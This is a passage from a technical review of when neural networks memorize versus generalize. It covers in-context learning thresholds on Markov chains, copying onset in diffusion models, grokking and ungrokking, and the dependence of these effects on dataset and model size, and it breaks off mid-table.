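Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities that the two parts give to the correct next state, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. With the loss $-\log p$, gradient descent pushes $g$ in proportion to $p_a - p_b$, towards whichever part predicts better at that moment. The gate also multiplies part $a$'s gradient by $g$ and part $b$'s by $1-g$. At $g = 0.95$, part $b$'s factor is 19 times smaller than part $a$'s.

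If the gate learns faster than the two parts, a part with a small early lead comes to control the output, even if the other part would eventually have predicted better. Below the lower threshold, 1-Mem takes the lead before 2-Gen has formed, while above it 2-Gen forms early enough to prevent this. The trailing part still receives some gradient, so it can keep improving slowly, and the gate shifts towards it if it becomes the better predictor. The later switch from 2-Gen to 2-Mem is therefore still possible.

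The gate is an intuitive picture, not a derivation from the transformer's equations. Park and colleagues provide some support for it, having found that a weighted average of the four ideal predictors reproduced their network's outputs almost exactly, as such a gate would. The argument also requires the weights to change faster than the parts being averaged, which this match doesn't show.

Based on a rough count, the transformer seems unlikely to run out of capacity at the lower threshold. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 94 chains have about 8,500 in total, far fewer than the transformer's roughly 91,000 weights.

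### Two interventions on learning speed

Changing the speeds directly gives stronger evidence. Gibson and colleagues slowed the development of 2-Gen by multiplying the gradient on the first layer's attention to the preceding state by 0.1, without changing how the network computed its outputs. They trained it for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. The lower threshold roughly doubled.

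A storage limit can't easily explain this, because the network had the same weights and could store the same chains as before. The experiment also counts against an explanation based on final losses, because cutting a gradient doesn't change the loss of either the ideal 1-Mem predictor or 2-Gen. Final losses could by themselves produce a threshold, since the ideal 1-Mem predictor gets worse as $K$ grows and eventually does worse than 2-Gen.

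In the other experiment, the researchers sped up memorization by giving the second MLP a learned vector that identified the chain behind each sequence. The network no longer had to work out the chain's identity from the sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The effect of speed is harder to isolate here, because the vectors also add weights, and perfect knowledge of the chain lowers the loss that a memorizing network can reach.

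Each intervention worked as intended, with little other effect. The reduced gradient delayed 2-Gen but not 1-Mem. The identifying vectors sped up 1-Mem when $K$ was small and did not change the timing of 2-Gen when $K$ was large.

The experiments confirm the direction of the shift but don't test a prediction of its size. If the whole 2-Gen mechanism had become ten times slower, and memorization time had followed Nguyen and Reddy's $K^{0.7}$ scaling, the threshold would have risen about 27-fold instead of twofold. The intervention slowed only one of the two attention patterns, and nobody has measured the memorization exponent for this network, so the difference between 27-fold and twofold doesn't refute the kinetic account.

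### Between the thresholds, generalization is temporary

For the middle range of $K$, Gibson and colleagues measured how long 2-Gen lasted. They started the clock at the abrupt fall in loss when 2-Gen appeared. They stopped it when training loss fell below the loss of the ideal 2-Gen predictor, which is impossible without some memorization. The duration grew steeply with $K$ and fitted

$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

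According to this formula, the duration becomes infinite at 7,000 chains. Most of the increase comes close to that point. Relative to its value at $K = 1{,}000$, the duration is:

| Number of chains | If $K_2^* = 7{,}000$ | If $K_2^* = 5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 6,000 | 36 | no limit |

The ratios in the middle column are $(6{,}000/3{,}000)^2 = 4$ and $(6{,}000/1{,}000)^2 = 36$. They leave out a linear offset that the researchers included in their fit. The last column shows how sensitive the durations are to the estimated threshold. It keeps the exponent at 2, although refitting with a different threshold would probably change the exponent.

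Memorization may leave part of the general solution in place. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers on a regression task until they overfitted the training tasks. The researchers then edited an MLP in the middle layer, keeping only the weight directions to which the output was most sensitive. This improved performance on new tasks, closing about half the gap to the best performance earlier in training, but worsened performance on the memorized tasks. The same edit to that layer's attention block only hurt performance.

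### The upper threshold is an extrapolation

No training run can show that a network will never memorize. Loss keeps falling slowly even at high diversity, and a network that still generalizes after a million steps might stop doing so after ten million. Gibson and colleagues therefore call the upper threshold a hypothesis. The 7,000 figure comes from fitting a curve to the median durations of four runs for each $K$ and finding where the curve becomes infinite.

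Their other estimate comes from counting memorized chains, meaning those on which the network's loss was more than 0.001 below that of the ideal 2-Gen predictor. Beyond about 256 chains, the network could memorize only some of them, and the fraction fell along a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000. The researchers extrapolated twice, first to estimate where each fraction would settle with unlimited training and then to extend the line to larger $K$. The two estimates agree on the order of magnitude but give different predictions for a network trained on 6,000 chains.

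A simple shortage of space would shrink the fraction of chains a network stores but never bring it to zero. For example, a network with room for exactly 256 chains could store half of 512 chains and a sixteenth of 4,096. If the fraction does reach zero, the network must eventually store fewer chains in total as the dataset grows. One possible reason is that each chain supplies only $1/K$ of the training sequences, so memorizing one hardly lowers the loss.

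Gibson and colleagues looked for the bottleneck by building a simplified model of 2-Mem. One MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the model averages these codes into a single vector, and another MLP combines that vector with the current state to predict the next state. They looked for the largest number of training chains at which the model could still beat the ideal 2-Gen predictor on those chains.

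Adding a hidden layer to the encoding MLP hardly changed this limit. Going from one hidden layer to two in the other MLP raised it from about 100 to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, and a longer vector raised it too. Recognizing a chain therefore seems fairly easy, while turning the identifying vector into the right transition table seems harder.

This is good evidence that the architecture limits memorization, but it doesn't confirm the value of 7,000. The corresponding MLP in the full transformer has only one hidden layer, and the simplified model with a one-hidden-layer MLP reached its limit at about 100 chains. The runs also lasted only 400,000 steps, so a model that memorized too slowly would look the same as one that couldn't memorize.

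Memorizing and generalizing also do not always need separate parts, since the same components of the simplified model can store chains at low diversity and estimate new ones at high diversity. The model cannot form an induction head, but it approximated 2-Gen on very diverse data when the vector had about 100 numbers or more, enough for a whole transition table.

### A theory without training time

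*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest mathematical case for a limit on what the network can represent. In its task, each sequence contains examples of a linear rule. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights form a task vector, which stays the same within a sequence and comes from a fixed set of $k$ vectors. The network must infer the rule from the examples and apply it to a new input.

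The network is a single attention layer without an MLP or the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into proportions. Its prediction is linear in about $d^2$ trainable numbers. Training it is therefore ridge regression, a least-squares fit with an L2 penalty, and Lu and colleagues could calculate the best values directly. Their solution does not depend on training time, so learning speed cannot affect it.

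They measured memorization as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With very long contexts and very large training sets, and a penalty close to zero, this gap is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\left(1 + \frac{c\rho}{1+\rho}\right) \text{ for } k < d, \qquad 0 \text{ for } k > d$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the noise and $c$ is the number of training sequences divided by $d$ times the context length. With 100 dimensions and no noise, the gap is 0.5 for 50 tasks, 0.1 for 90 tasks and zero beyond 100. These numbers have a simple geometric meaning. Fifty task vectors cover only 50 of the 100 directions, so a new vector has on average half of its squared length in directions that training never covered.

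This network cannot store a hundred separate vectors and pick the right one. An ideal memorizer would compare the context with every stored vector, which requires a strongly nonlinear calculation. Lu and colleagues show that such a memorizer would keep a substantial advantage on its training tasks until $k$ was exponentially large in $d$. The transition at $k = d$ therefore reflects which functions linear attention can compute, not how many items a more flexible network could store. It resembles the upper threshold for Markov chains in that memorization isn't available as a final solution. Cagnetta and Christensen say this is why Lu and colleagues saw no later switch from in-context learning to memorization as the amount of data grew.

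Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax attention and MLPs. The gap again approached zero as diversity increased, at a value of $k$ somewhat below $d$, so the transition also happens in ordinary transformers. But these networks could in principle perform nonlinear recall, and the researchers stopped training some of the larger ones early. The experiment therefore can't show whether the networks lacked the capacity to memorize or would have memorized with more training.

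*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) works out the full course of training for a network very similar to linear attention. The network's weights separate into independent directions, and each approaches its final value at its own fixed rate. Some directions take much longer than others, but a fast one can't delay a slow one. Including training time in a model of linear attention therefore isn't enough to make solutions compete. Competition like that at the lower threshold needs parts that change each other's gradients, as the gate does.

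On these regression tasks, diversity also changes the data. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* argues that this accounts for much of the effect, whatever the architecture. As the number of tasks grows, the task vectors cover all directions more evenly and their statistics approach those of a Gaussian distribution, so the extra structure that only a memorizer can use becomes weaker. This account doesn't rule out a race, because in many models of learning speed, a weaker pattern in the data is also learned more slowly.

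## How does the crossover time depend on the amount of data?

More training data can delay the crossover or bring it forward, depending on whether the network memorizes after or before it generalizes. Diffusion models, for example, generalize first, and a larger dataset takes them longer to memorize, so the crossover comes later. In grokking, the network memorizes first. A larger dataset makes the memorized answers harder to maintain, so the general solution usually takes over sooner.

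### Copying starts later in larger image sets

Bonnaire and colleagues measured the delay by training their face generators on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs. They used U-Nets, a common type of network for generating images. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are better.

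In a U-Net with 4 million weights, FID reached its lowest value after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of photographs $n$. Near-copies of training photographs began to appear after about $300n$ steps. The two times are equal at $n \approx 330$. With fewer photographs, the network starts to copy before it can produce good new faces. With more, there is a window in which training can safely stop:

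| Photographs $n$ | Good new faces from step | Copies from step | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 | none |
| 330 | 100,000 | 99,000 | about to open |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million | 9.7 million steps |

One network trained on 1,024 photographs fits the third row well. It produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but by 1.62 million steps 47% of its output was copies. The last row is less certain because the run on 32,768 photographs lasted 11 million steps, only 12% past the predicted start of copying, and its loss on unseen photographs was still close to its training loss.

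Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the network's width $W$ from 16 to 64, which raised the number of weights from 1 million to 16 million. The time to produce good faces and the time to start copying were both inversely proportional to $W$. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 therefore halves them, to about 50,000 steps and about $150n$ steps. The window between them still appears only above about 330 photographs, but it lasts half as long. They tested only three widths over a short range, though, and on simple synthetic data only the memorization time clearly followed this pattern.

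A larger dataset delays copying even when each photograph is presented equally often. With a fixed batch size, doubling the dataset halves how often each photograph comes up, which would double the number of steps needed if memorizing a photograph took a fixed number of presentations. To remove this effect, Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, with 128 to 512 photographs. Copying still began at a time proportional to $n$, so the network needed about four times as many presentations of each photograph with 512 photographs as with 128.

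This control varied the number of photographs by only a factor of four. But with the same full-batch training on synthetic data drawn from two overlapping clouds in eight dimensions, the delay grew in proportion to the number of points, up to 4,096.

### Why memorization time is proportional to the dataset

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the proportionality in a simpler network. It has $p$ hidden neurons whose input weights keep their random starting values, so training changes only the output weights. The loss is then a quadratic function of those weights, and gradient descent splits into independent directions. The remaining error in each direction shrinks as

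$$e^{-c\lambda t}$$

where $c$ is the same for every direction and $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between the hidden neurons' outputs. The time needed to learn a direction is therefore proportional to $1/\lambda$, the inverse of its eigenvalue.

To find the learning times, it is enough to know the eigenvalues. Suppose there are many more neurons than training examples and many more examples than input dimensions $d$. The eigenvalues then fall into three groups:

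- About $d$ of them are large, roughly $p/d$, and don't depend on $n$. They carry the part of the solution that any sample from the same source would give, and the network learns this part in a fixed time.
- About $n$ of them are much smaller, roughly $p/n$. They carry the details of individual examples, which take about $n/d$ times as long to learn, up to a constant.
- The rest affect neither training loss nor test loss.

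The small eigenvalues shrink as $n$ grows because each example contributes only $1/n$ of the correlation matrix, which is an average over the training set. The calculation uses the whole dataset at every step, so repetition of examples does not cause this shrinkage.

The theory also indicates where strict proportionality should fail. According to the formula for the smallest relevant eigenvalue, memorization time grows as

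$$\frac{n}{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{n/p}\bigr)^2}$$

if one neglects a small constant. The denominator lengthens the time by a factor of 1.2 when $n$ is a hundredth of $p$, and by a factor of 4 when it is a quarter. The line should thus bend upwards as the dataset approaches what the network can store, much as the general solution's lifetime did in the Markov-chain transformer.

In this model the data are pure Gaussian noise and the hidden features never change, so it leaves out most of what makes photographs hard. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, reach the same proportionality for a wider class of models, called kernel methods, which include a standard approximation of very wide networks. Their argument concerns the last stage of image generation, when little noise remains. Close to a training image, the exact minimum of the loss points straight back to that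 image. Learning it means fitting a separate small patch around each of $n$ images, and each patch contains only $1/n$ of the data. The time this takes is at least proportional to

$$\frac{n}{\sigma^\nu}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\nu$ depends on the smoothness of the kernel. It is 1 for the ReLU approximation and 2 for random features, so halving the noise doubles the time in one case and quadruples it in the other. Strictly, this is only a lower bound on the slowest part of the patch. Simulated networks with one hidden layer followed it closely, including ones whose features could change during training.

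### The same law in larger image models and in text

Favero and colleagues tested the law on networks far larger than Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Nets. They trained image generators with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They also trained a text diffusion model with 165 million weights on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. This model fills in masked characters instead of removing noise from pixels. Memorization time was approximately proportional to the number of training items in both cases, and also when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

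The image generator trained on 16,384 pictures produced no copies and had its lowest FID when its training and validation losses separated. By the end of training, its copy rate was only 1%, compared with up to 100% for generators trained on smaller sets.

Another of their experiments shows that the early solution depends little on the particular training set. They trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Before memorization, the networks produced nearly identical faces from the same starting noise, but afterwards their outputs diverged towards their respective training sets.

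This law is most useful if it can predict when to stop training on a new dataset. Favero and colleagues fitted it on sets of at most 2,048 pictures, and its prediction for 16,384 pictures was within 12% of the measured memorization time. However, the constant depends on the set-up. In their Stable Diffusion run, the early-stopping point came after about one step per training image, compared with about 300 in the face experiments. The exponent also varies, and Nguyen and Reddy measured 0.7 for MLPs that memorize labels.

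Even a long window before copying begins may be too short for the network to learn everything worth learning. Favero and colleagues also trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. For one such grammar, learning all the rules should in theory take about 4,096 strings. Networks trained on fewer strings produced fully valid strings only when they began to copy their training data. With 16,384 strings, the network produced new valid strings after about 4,000 steps and began copying much later. With too little data, stopping training early avoids copying, but the network will have learned only the lower-level rules.

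### Steps or passes through the data?

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) replicated the dependence on dataset size on CIFAR-10, but not the earlier finding about repetition. They trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 images and recorded when test loss separated from training loss. With a fixed batch size, this time was proportional to the number of images. It was also inversely proportional to batch size, for batches of 16 to 128, so the networks began to memorize after a fixed number of passes through the data.

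That contradicts the full-batch control. If each batch contains the whole dataset, a pass is a single step, so a fixed number of passes would mean the same number of steps for every $n$. Favero and colleagues side with Bonnaire and colleagues. They report that memorization began after essentially the same number of steps with small batches as with full ones. The two rules give different advice:

| Change | If passes set the time | If steps set the time |
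|---|---|---|
| Twice as many pictures, same batch size | Twice as many steps | Twice as many steps |
| Same pictures, batch twice as large | Half as many steps | Same number of steps |
| Twice as many pictures, batch twice as large | Same number of steps | Twice as many steps |

Marion and Wu used the Adam optimizer, whereas the face experiments used gradient descent with momentum. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Bonnaire and colleagues repeated their full-batch test on synthetic data with Adam and still found a time proportional to $n$. Batch size may matter more. Averaging over more examples makes each step less noisy, which could speed up learning when batches are small but stop helping when they are large. This is a guess, and the small-batch result from Favero and colleagues doesn't fit it easily. Until someone resolves the conflict, a stopping rule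 calibrated on a small dataset is safe only at the batch size used to calibrate it.

Marion and Wu also found that image quality improved, got worse and then improved again during the early phase. The changes were the same size whether they compared the output with training pictures or unseen ones. They point out a similar bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' curves. They have no explanation for it, and they did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection. A network stopped while quality is temporarily worse could therefore produce poor images even though it does not copy its training pictures.

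### Memorized answers get more expensive, a rule does not

In grokking, the network memorizes first, and the size of the dataset affects which solution it ends up with. Varma and colleagues explain this by each solution's efficiency, meaning how large its output scores are for a given amount of weight. Weight decay favours the more efficient solution.

When the training set gains an example, a general rule already gives the right answer and doesn't have to change, but a memorizer needs more weight to store the new answer. Memorizing a handful of examples takes very little weight, probably less than building a rule. But the weight needed to memorize rises with the number of examples $D$, while the weight needed for the rule stays flat, so the two are equal at some critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$. Above that size, training favors the rule.

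Varma and colleagues measured how much weight memorization and the general rule each need by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. To get networks that only memorized, they gave the training sums random answers. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large parts of the addition table and checked that at least 95% of the output came from the rotation mechanism. As the number of training sums rose, memorizers needed more weight to reach the same output score, while networks that used the rule needed the same amount. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizers needed less weight than some of the networks that used the rule.

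The critical size also bears on the crossover time. In the two-contribution model with decay, let $a$ be the memorizer and $b$ the rule. While the memorizer holds the error at its own break-even point $r_a$, the rule grows at the rate

$$k_b\,(r_a - r_b)$$

where $r_b$ is the rule's break-even point. With the earlier numbers, this is $1 \times (0.10 - 0.02) = 0.08$. A smaller dataset makes memorizing cheaper, which lowers $r_a$. If $r_a$ falls to 0.03, the rate is 0.01 and the takeover takes about eight times as long. If it falls to 0.02, the takeover never happens. The wait should therefore grow without limit as the dataset shrinks towards the critical size.

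Grokking time rises very steeply as the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues describe this rise as faster than exponential in the original data from Power and colleagues, and they list it as an unsolved puzzle. The two-contribution model explains why the time should diverge but not why the rise has this shape.

### Taking data away after grokking

If a network trained on a small dataset has not yet grokked, training may favor memorization at that dataset size, or the network may just need more time. To distinguish these possibilities, Varma and colleagues trained networks on every sum until their outputs came entirely from the general rule, then continued training on only a small subset of the sums. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The researchers call this "ungrokking".

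The result is strong evidence for a change in the final preference, since training replaced the rule even though the starting conditions favored it. Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation, because the networks received no new examples that conflicted with the old ones.

The theory also predicts that stronger weight decay should change how fast the network ungroks but not the dataset size at which it does so, because it raises the penalty on both solutions together. When Varma and colleagues varied weight decay, the curves of final accuracy against dataset size almost coincided. They also found ungrokking on nine other tasks, and on most of them the threshold dataset size was again independent of weight decay.

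They expected that some networks trained on close to the critical number of sums might end up with a mixture of both solutions. They trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six finished with middling accuracy on unseen sums. Many others paused there for millions of epochs. One run on 1,532 sums reached 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%.

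However, the critical size varies with a network's training history. Networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% accuracy when their training set was cut to 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from scratch needed roughly 2,000 to reach about 70%. Varma and colleagues conclude that $D_{\text{crit}}$ is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which version of each solution a network finds. The smaller figure is a better guide to which solution the objective favors, and the larger one to what a new network will learn in the time available.

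Networks trained without weight decay can also need a minimum amount of data to grok. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a two-layer network that groks under plain full-batch gradient descent, with no explicit regularization, if the training set covers a large enough fraction of the table. With regularization or adaptive optimizers such as Adam, it grokked sooner and from a smaller fraction. The efficiency theory as it stands doesn't cover this case, but Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself is similarly biased toward efficient solutions.

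### How much faster does grokking get?

Above the critical size, more data shortens the wait. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, estimated by how much, using 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers on modular arithmetic. The fitted law for the time at which the network generalizes is

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto \frac{1}{D^{2.04}\,\lambda^{0.64}\,\eta^{0.50}\,H^{0.27}}$$

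where $H$ is the network's width, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, which reports the same sweep, Kataria defines $D$ as the fraction of the dataset used for training. Going from 30% of the table to 60% would cut the time to about a quarter, a much stronger effect than that of any other factor in the formula.

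The law accounts for 73% of the variation in the data, or 82% if the factors can interact. That is good enough to rank the factors, but any one prediction can be far off. A power law also gives a finite crossover time for every dataset, however small, so it can't describe what happens near a critical size and is best read as a summary of the sizes in the sweep. If the true crossover time diverges at some minimum fraction of the data, the fitted exponent would depend on how close the sweep came to that minimum.

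As in diffusion models, the constants do not transfer between training setups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fits separate laws for memorization time and generalization time in small transformers. The laws gave qualitatively correct predictions for new dataset sizes, but they had to be recalibrated for each training protocol.

### When more data slows generalization down

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports a task on which generalization does not keep getting faster as the dataset grows. Transformers read two five-letter strings from the DNA alphabet and had to fill in a six-by-six table of scores showing how well the strings align. Each entry follows from three of its neighbours by a fixed rule, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole table was right. Training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 pairs of strings.

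On the alignment task, the networks reached high accuracy on unseen pairs in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size, and larger datasets required more steps. On three-digit multiplication, the number of steps fell as the dataset grew, then levelled off. Changing the network depth or batch size shifted the best dataset size for the alignment task but did not remove the slowdown with larger datasets.

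With the larger training sets, accuracy on the training pairs and on unseen pairs rose almost together, so the network was not memorizing first and switching to the rule later. The remaining delay was the time it took to learn the rule, which the efficiency theory does not cover.

So and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the network fits the data both by learning a rule and by memorizing individual answers, and memorizing gets slower as the dataset grows. To measure this, they attached to each table four random bits that the network could only memorize. The network learned the bits and the tables at a similar pace when it had few examples, but with many examples it learned the tables first and took much longer to learn the bits.

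The other explanation is that small datasets contain chance correlations that help the network learn. So and colleagues studied this with Rule 90, a simple program that updates a row of 20 cells. Each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Over all possible rows, neither neighbour alone is correlated with the result, so the network has to discover both at once. But in a random sample of $D$ rows, one neighbour will correlate slightly with the result by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt{D}$. This is 2.2% for 2,000 rows and 0.2% for 200,000. Such a weak correlation can help the network start learning the rule, even though the correlation itself is useless on new data.

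So and colleagues tested this by deliberately introducing correlations between single cells and results, using only training rows with 13 to 15 ones. With large datasets, the networks then learned the rule in far fewer steps, as measured on ordinary unseen rows. In another test with 2,000 rows, they removed these correlations from the first update, and networks took longer on average to fit the training data. Both changes also altered other properties of the rows, so neither test completely isolates the effect of the correlations. Nobody has yet measured comparable accidental correlations in the alignment task.

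Chance patterns in the data also started the growth of in-context learning in Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, where the majority label in each context gave a weak early signal. But the strength of that signal depends on the length of the context, so adding items to the dataset does not weaken it. This may be why they saw no such slowdown.

### The unit of time changes the law

The sweet spot exists only when training time is counted in steps. Counting passes through the data instead, So and colleagues always found an earlier crossover with larger datasets. They used 160 examples per step, so a pass through 5,000 examples took about 31 steps and a pass through 100,000 took 625. A network could therefore need ten times as many steps on the larger set and still make only half as many passes.

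The same conversion changes every other law in this area. For a fixed batch size, the number of examples processed is proportional to the number of steps, and the number of passes is that number divided by the size of the dataset:

| Measurement, at a fixed batch size | In steps or examples processed | In passes |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model produces good images | Constant | Falls as $1/n$ |
| Diffusion model starts to copy | Grows as $n$ | Constant |
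| Network groks, if Kataria's exponent applies | Falls as $D^{-2.04}$ | Falls as $D^{-3.04}$ |

Full-batch training needs a different conversion because each step is one pass through the data. An exponent of $-2.04$ in steps becomes $-1.04$ in examples processed, so doubling the data would cut the steps about fourfold but the computation only about twofold. Comparing two grokking studies can therefore mislead if only one of them fixes the batch size. Batch size may also change the speed of the transition itself. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) derives and measures how the time a network takes to move from memorizing to generalizing depends on batch size, learning rate and weight decay.

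The best unit for measuring crossover time depends on the question. Steps are useful for choosing a checkpoint, examples processed for estimating training compute, and passes through the data for studying whether repetition causes memorization.

### Thresholds and unfinished runs

Every measured crossover time depends on a threshold, such as 98% accuracy or a certain gap between two losses. If changing the threshold multiplies all the times by the same factor, their scaling with the amount of data stays the same. Bonnaire and colleagues changed their definition of a copy without affecting the proportionality, and Favero and colleagues found exponents close to 1 at several sizes of loss gap.

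But a threshold can change the exponent if the transition is more gradual in larger datasets, as Marion and Wu found for copying. Suppose that copying always starts at $300n$ steps, and that the copy rate reaches 5% at $350n$ steps in a small dataset but at $450n$ in one eight times as large. The time to reach 5% then grows 10.3-fold instead of eightfold, which gives an exponent of 1.12 instead of 1.

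Unfinished runs are a more serious problem. So and colleagues state that they stopped every run after 50,000 steps and averaged only those that had reached the threshold. If five networks needed 20,000, 30,000, 45,000, 70,000 and 120,000 steps, their true average would be 57,000, but the three that finished in time would average about 32,000. Leaving out unfinished runs therefore makes the hardest settings look easier than they are. It could even make an intermediate dataset size falsely appear to have the shortest crossover time, if only the fastest networks finish at that size and nearly all finish at a larger one.

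For grokking, the hardest settings are usually the small datasets, so leaving out unfinished runs makes the curve look flatter than it is. Kataria's sweep also contains a sharp boundary, at a weight decay of about 1.0, between configurations that grok and those that don't. The fitted law can describe only the configurations that grok, because the rest have no grokking time to fit.

The median is safer than the average as long as more than half of the runs finish. In the example with five networks, the median is 45,000 steps, and the two unfinished runs don't affect it because their times must be longer than that. A critical dataset size estimated from runs that are all too short can't be corrected this way. Varma and colleagues guess that with more training, many of their networks with middling accuracy would have generalized fully, and many of those that had not generalized at all would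 have done so at least partly. If they are right, part of the difference between 2,000 sums and 800 to 1,000 is due to a lack of training time.

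## How does model size change the race?

For a fixed dataset, a larger network usually needs fewer passes through the data to memorize it, and also fewer to learn a general rule. Which solution comes first therefore depends on which of the two speeds up more. Song and Ye measured both in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using small transformers that learned division modulo a prime number $p$. (Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3.)

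### Timing each solution separately

A network may store some answers while it is still learning the rule, so its training curve doesn't show how long memorization alone would take. Song and Ye therefore trained each size of network on two kinds of data:

- **The division table.** The network saw half of the table. Its generalization time, $T_{\text{gen}}$, is the first epoch (pass through the training data) at which it got 99% of the other half right.
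- **Random labels.** The network saw equally many random sequences with random labels from the same vocabulary, so it could only memorize. Its memorization time, $T_{\text{mem}}$, is the first epoch at which it got 99% of these labels right.

The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and only their width varied. For each size, Song and Ye used ten random seeds and ten primes from 97 to 139. They trained each model with strong weight decay for up to 5,000 epochs.

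On the division table, they also recorded the delay between reaching 99% accuracy on the training half and reaching 98% on the other half. They say grokking begins at the smallest model size where all ten runs show a delay. Even a one-epoch delay counts, so this is a much milder effect than the one Power and colleagues first reported. In one run with $p = 113$ and about 554,000 parameters (weights), training accuracy reached 99% after 55 epochs and accuracy on unseen equations after 95.

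### How much can a network store?

A random label from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens contains $\log_2 V$ bits of information. For $p = 113$ the vocabulary has 115 tokens, so each random label contains 6.85 bits. The training set is half the table, or 6,328 equations, so its labels would contain about 43,000 bits in total.

If a network gives the right label a probability $q$, it has stored $\log_2 V + \log_2 q$ bits about that example. A probability of 1/2 therefore counts as 5.85 bits. Song and Ye added this up over random datasets of increasing size and took the highest total as the network's capacity. Capacity rose by 0.785 bits per parameter. They then defined the capacity fraction as

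$$f = \frac{\text{bits in the dataset}}{0.785 \times P}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. For $p = 113$, $f$ equals 1 at about 55,000 parameters. The capacity measurements themselves cover only networks with roughly 5,600 to 21,000 parameters, so every value of $f$ for a larger network relies on extrapolation.

The method comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which estimated a much higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-style transformers trained on random tokens. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter for transformers that memorized random binary strings, close to Song and Ye's value. Numerical precision explains little of the spread between these estimates. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

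Training time explains more. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which transformers stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times. Measured capacity therefore depends partly on how fast a model learns, so it is hard to treat capacity and learning speed as separate explanations.

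Basareh and colleagues also dispute that capacity grows in proportion to parameters. They tuned the training settings for each dataset and allowed up to 40,000 passes over the data. The width a one-layer transformer needed to memorize $N$ random facts grew only as the logarithm of $N$, for up to about 50,000 facts. Some of the disagreement is about which parameters to count, because their count excludes the table of token embeddings, which grows with the number of facts.

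### Room to memorize is not enough

As the networks got larger, Song and Ye saw three outcomes in turn:

1. The smallest networks did badly on both halves of the table.
2. Somewhat larger ones generalized without a delay.
3. The largest fitted the training half first and generalized later, which is grokking.

Networks kept generalizing immediately even when they had more than enough room to memorize the training set. For $p = 107$, a network with 137,000 parameters had room for about 2.8 times the training set, yet at least one of its ten runs generalized with no delay. If capacity alone determined the network size at which grokking starts, it would start at about $f = 1$, where the network first has room for all the answers.

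A model with enough capacity to memorize every answer won't necessarily do so, because gradient descent may reach the rule much sooner. Once the rule gives the right answers, little error is left to drive memorization, just as attention left little for the MLP to learn in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

Morris and colleagues describe the opposite order for ordinary text. In their experiments, models memorized until their capacity was full, and loss on unseen text started to improve only on datasets too large to memorize fully. But they compared models at the end of long training runs on datasets of different sizes, while Song and Ye's result describes which solution a model learns first. Morris and colleagues' random-token experiments passed a set of 16,000 sequences through the network about 128,000 times. A model trained for that long can memorize as much as its capacity allows, even if it generalized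 well earlier.

### Two laws for the two times

Song and Ye fitted one formula to each time, both in epochs:

$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{a} P^{-b}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{\gamma f}$$

The fit to all ten primes gave an $A$ of about 802 million, an $a$ of −0.452 and a $b$ of 1.11 for generalization time, and a $B$ of 2.94 and a $\gamma$ of 15.5 for memorization time. Each law accounts for about 87% of the variation in the logarithm of the time it predicts.

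Doubling the size of the network cuts generalization time by a factor of about 2.2, whatever the starting size. Memorization time depends on size only through $f$, and because $f$ is in an exponent, the effect of doubling is enormous when the network is nearly full and small when it is mostly empty. For $p = 113$ the formulas give:

| Parameters | Capacity fraction $f$ | Epochs to generalize | Epochs to memorize |
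|---|---|---|---|
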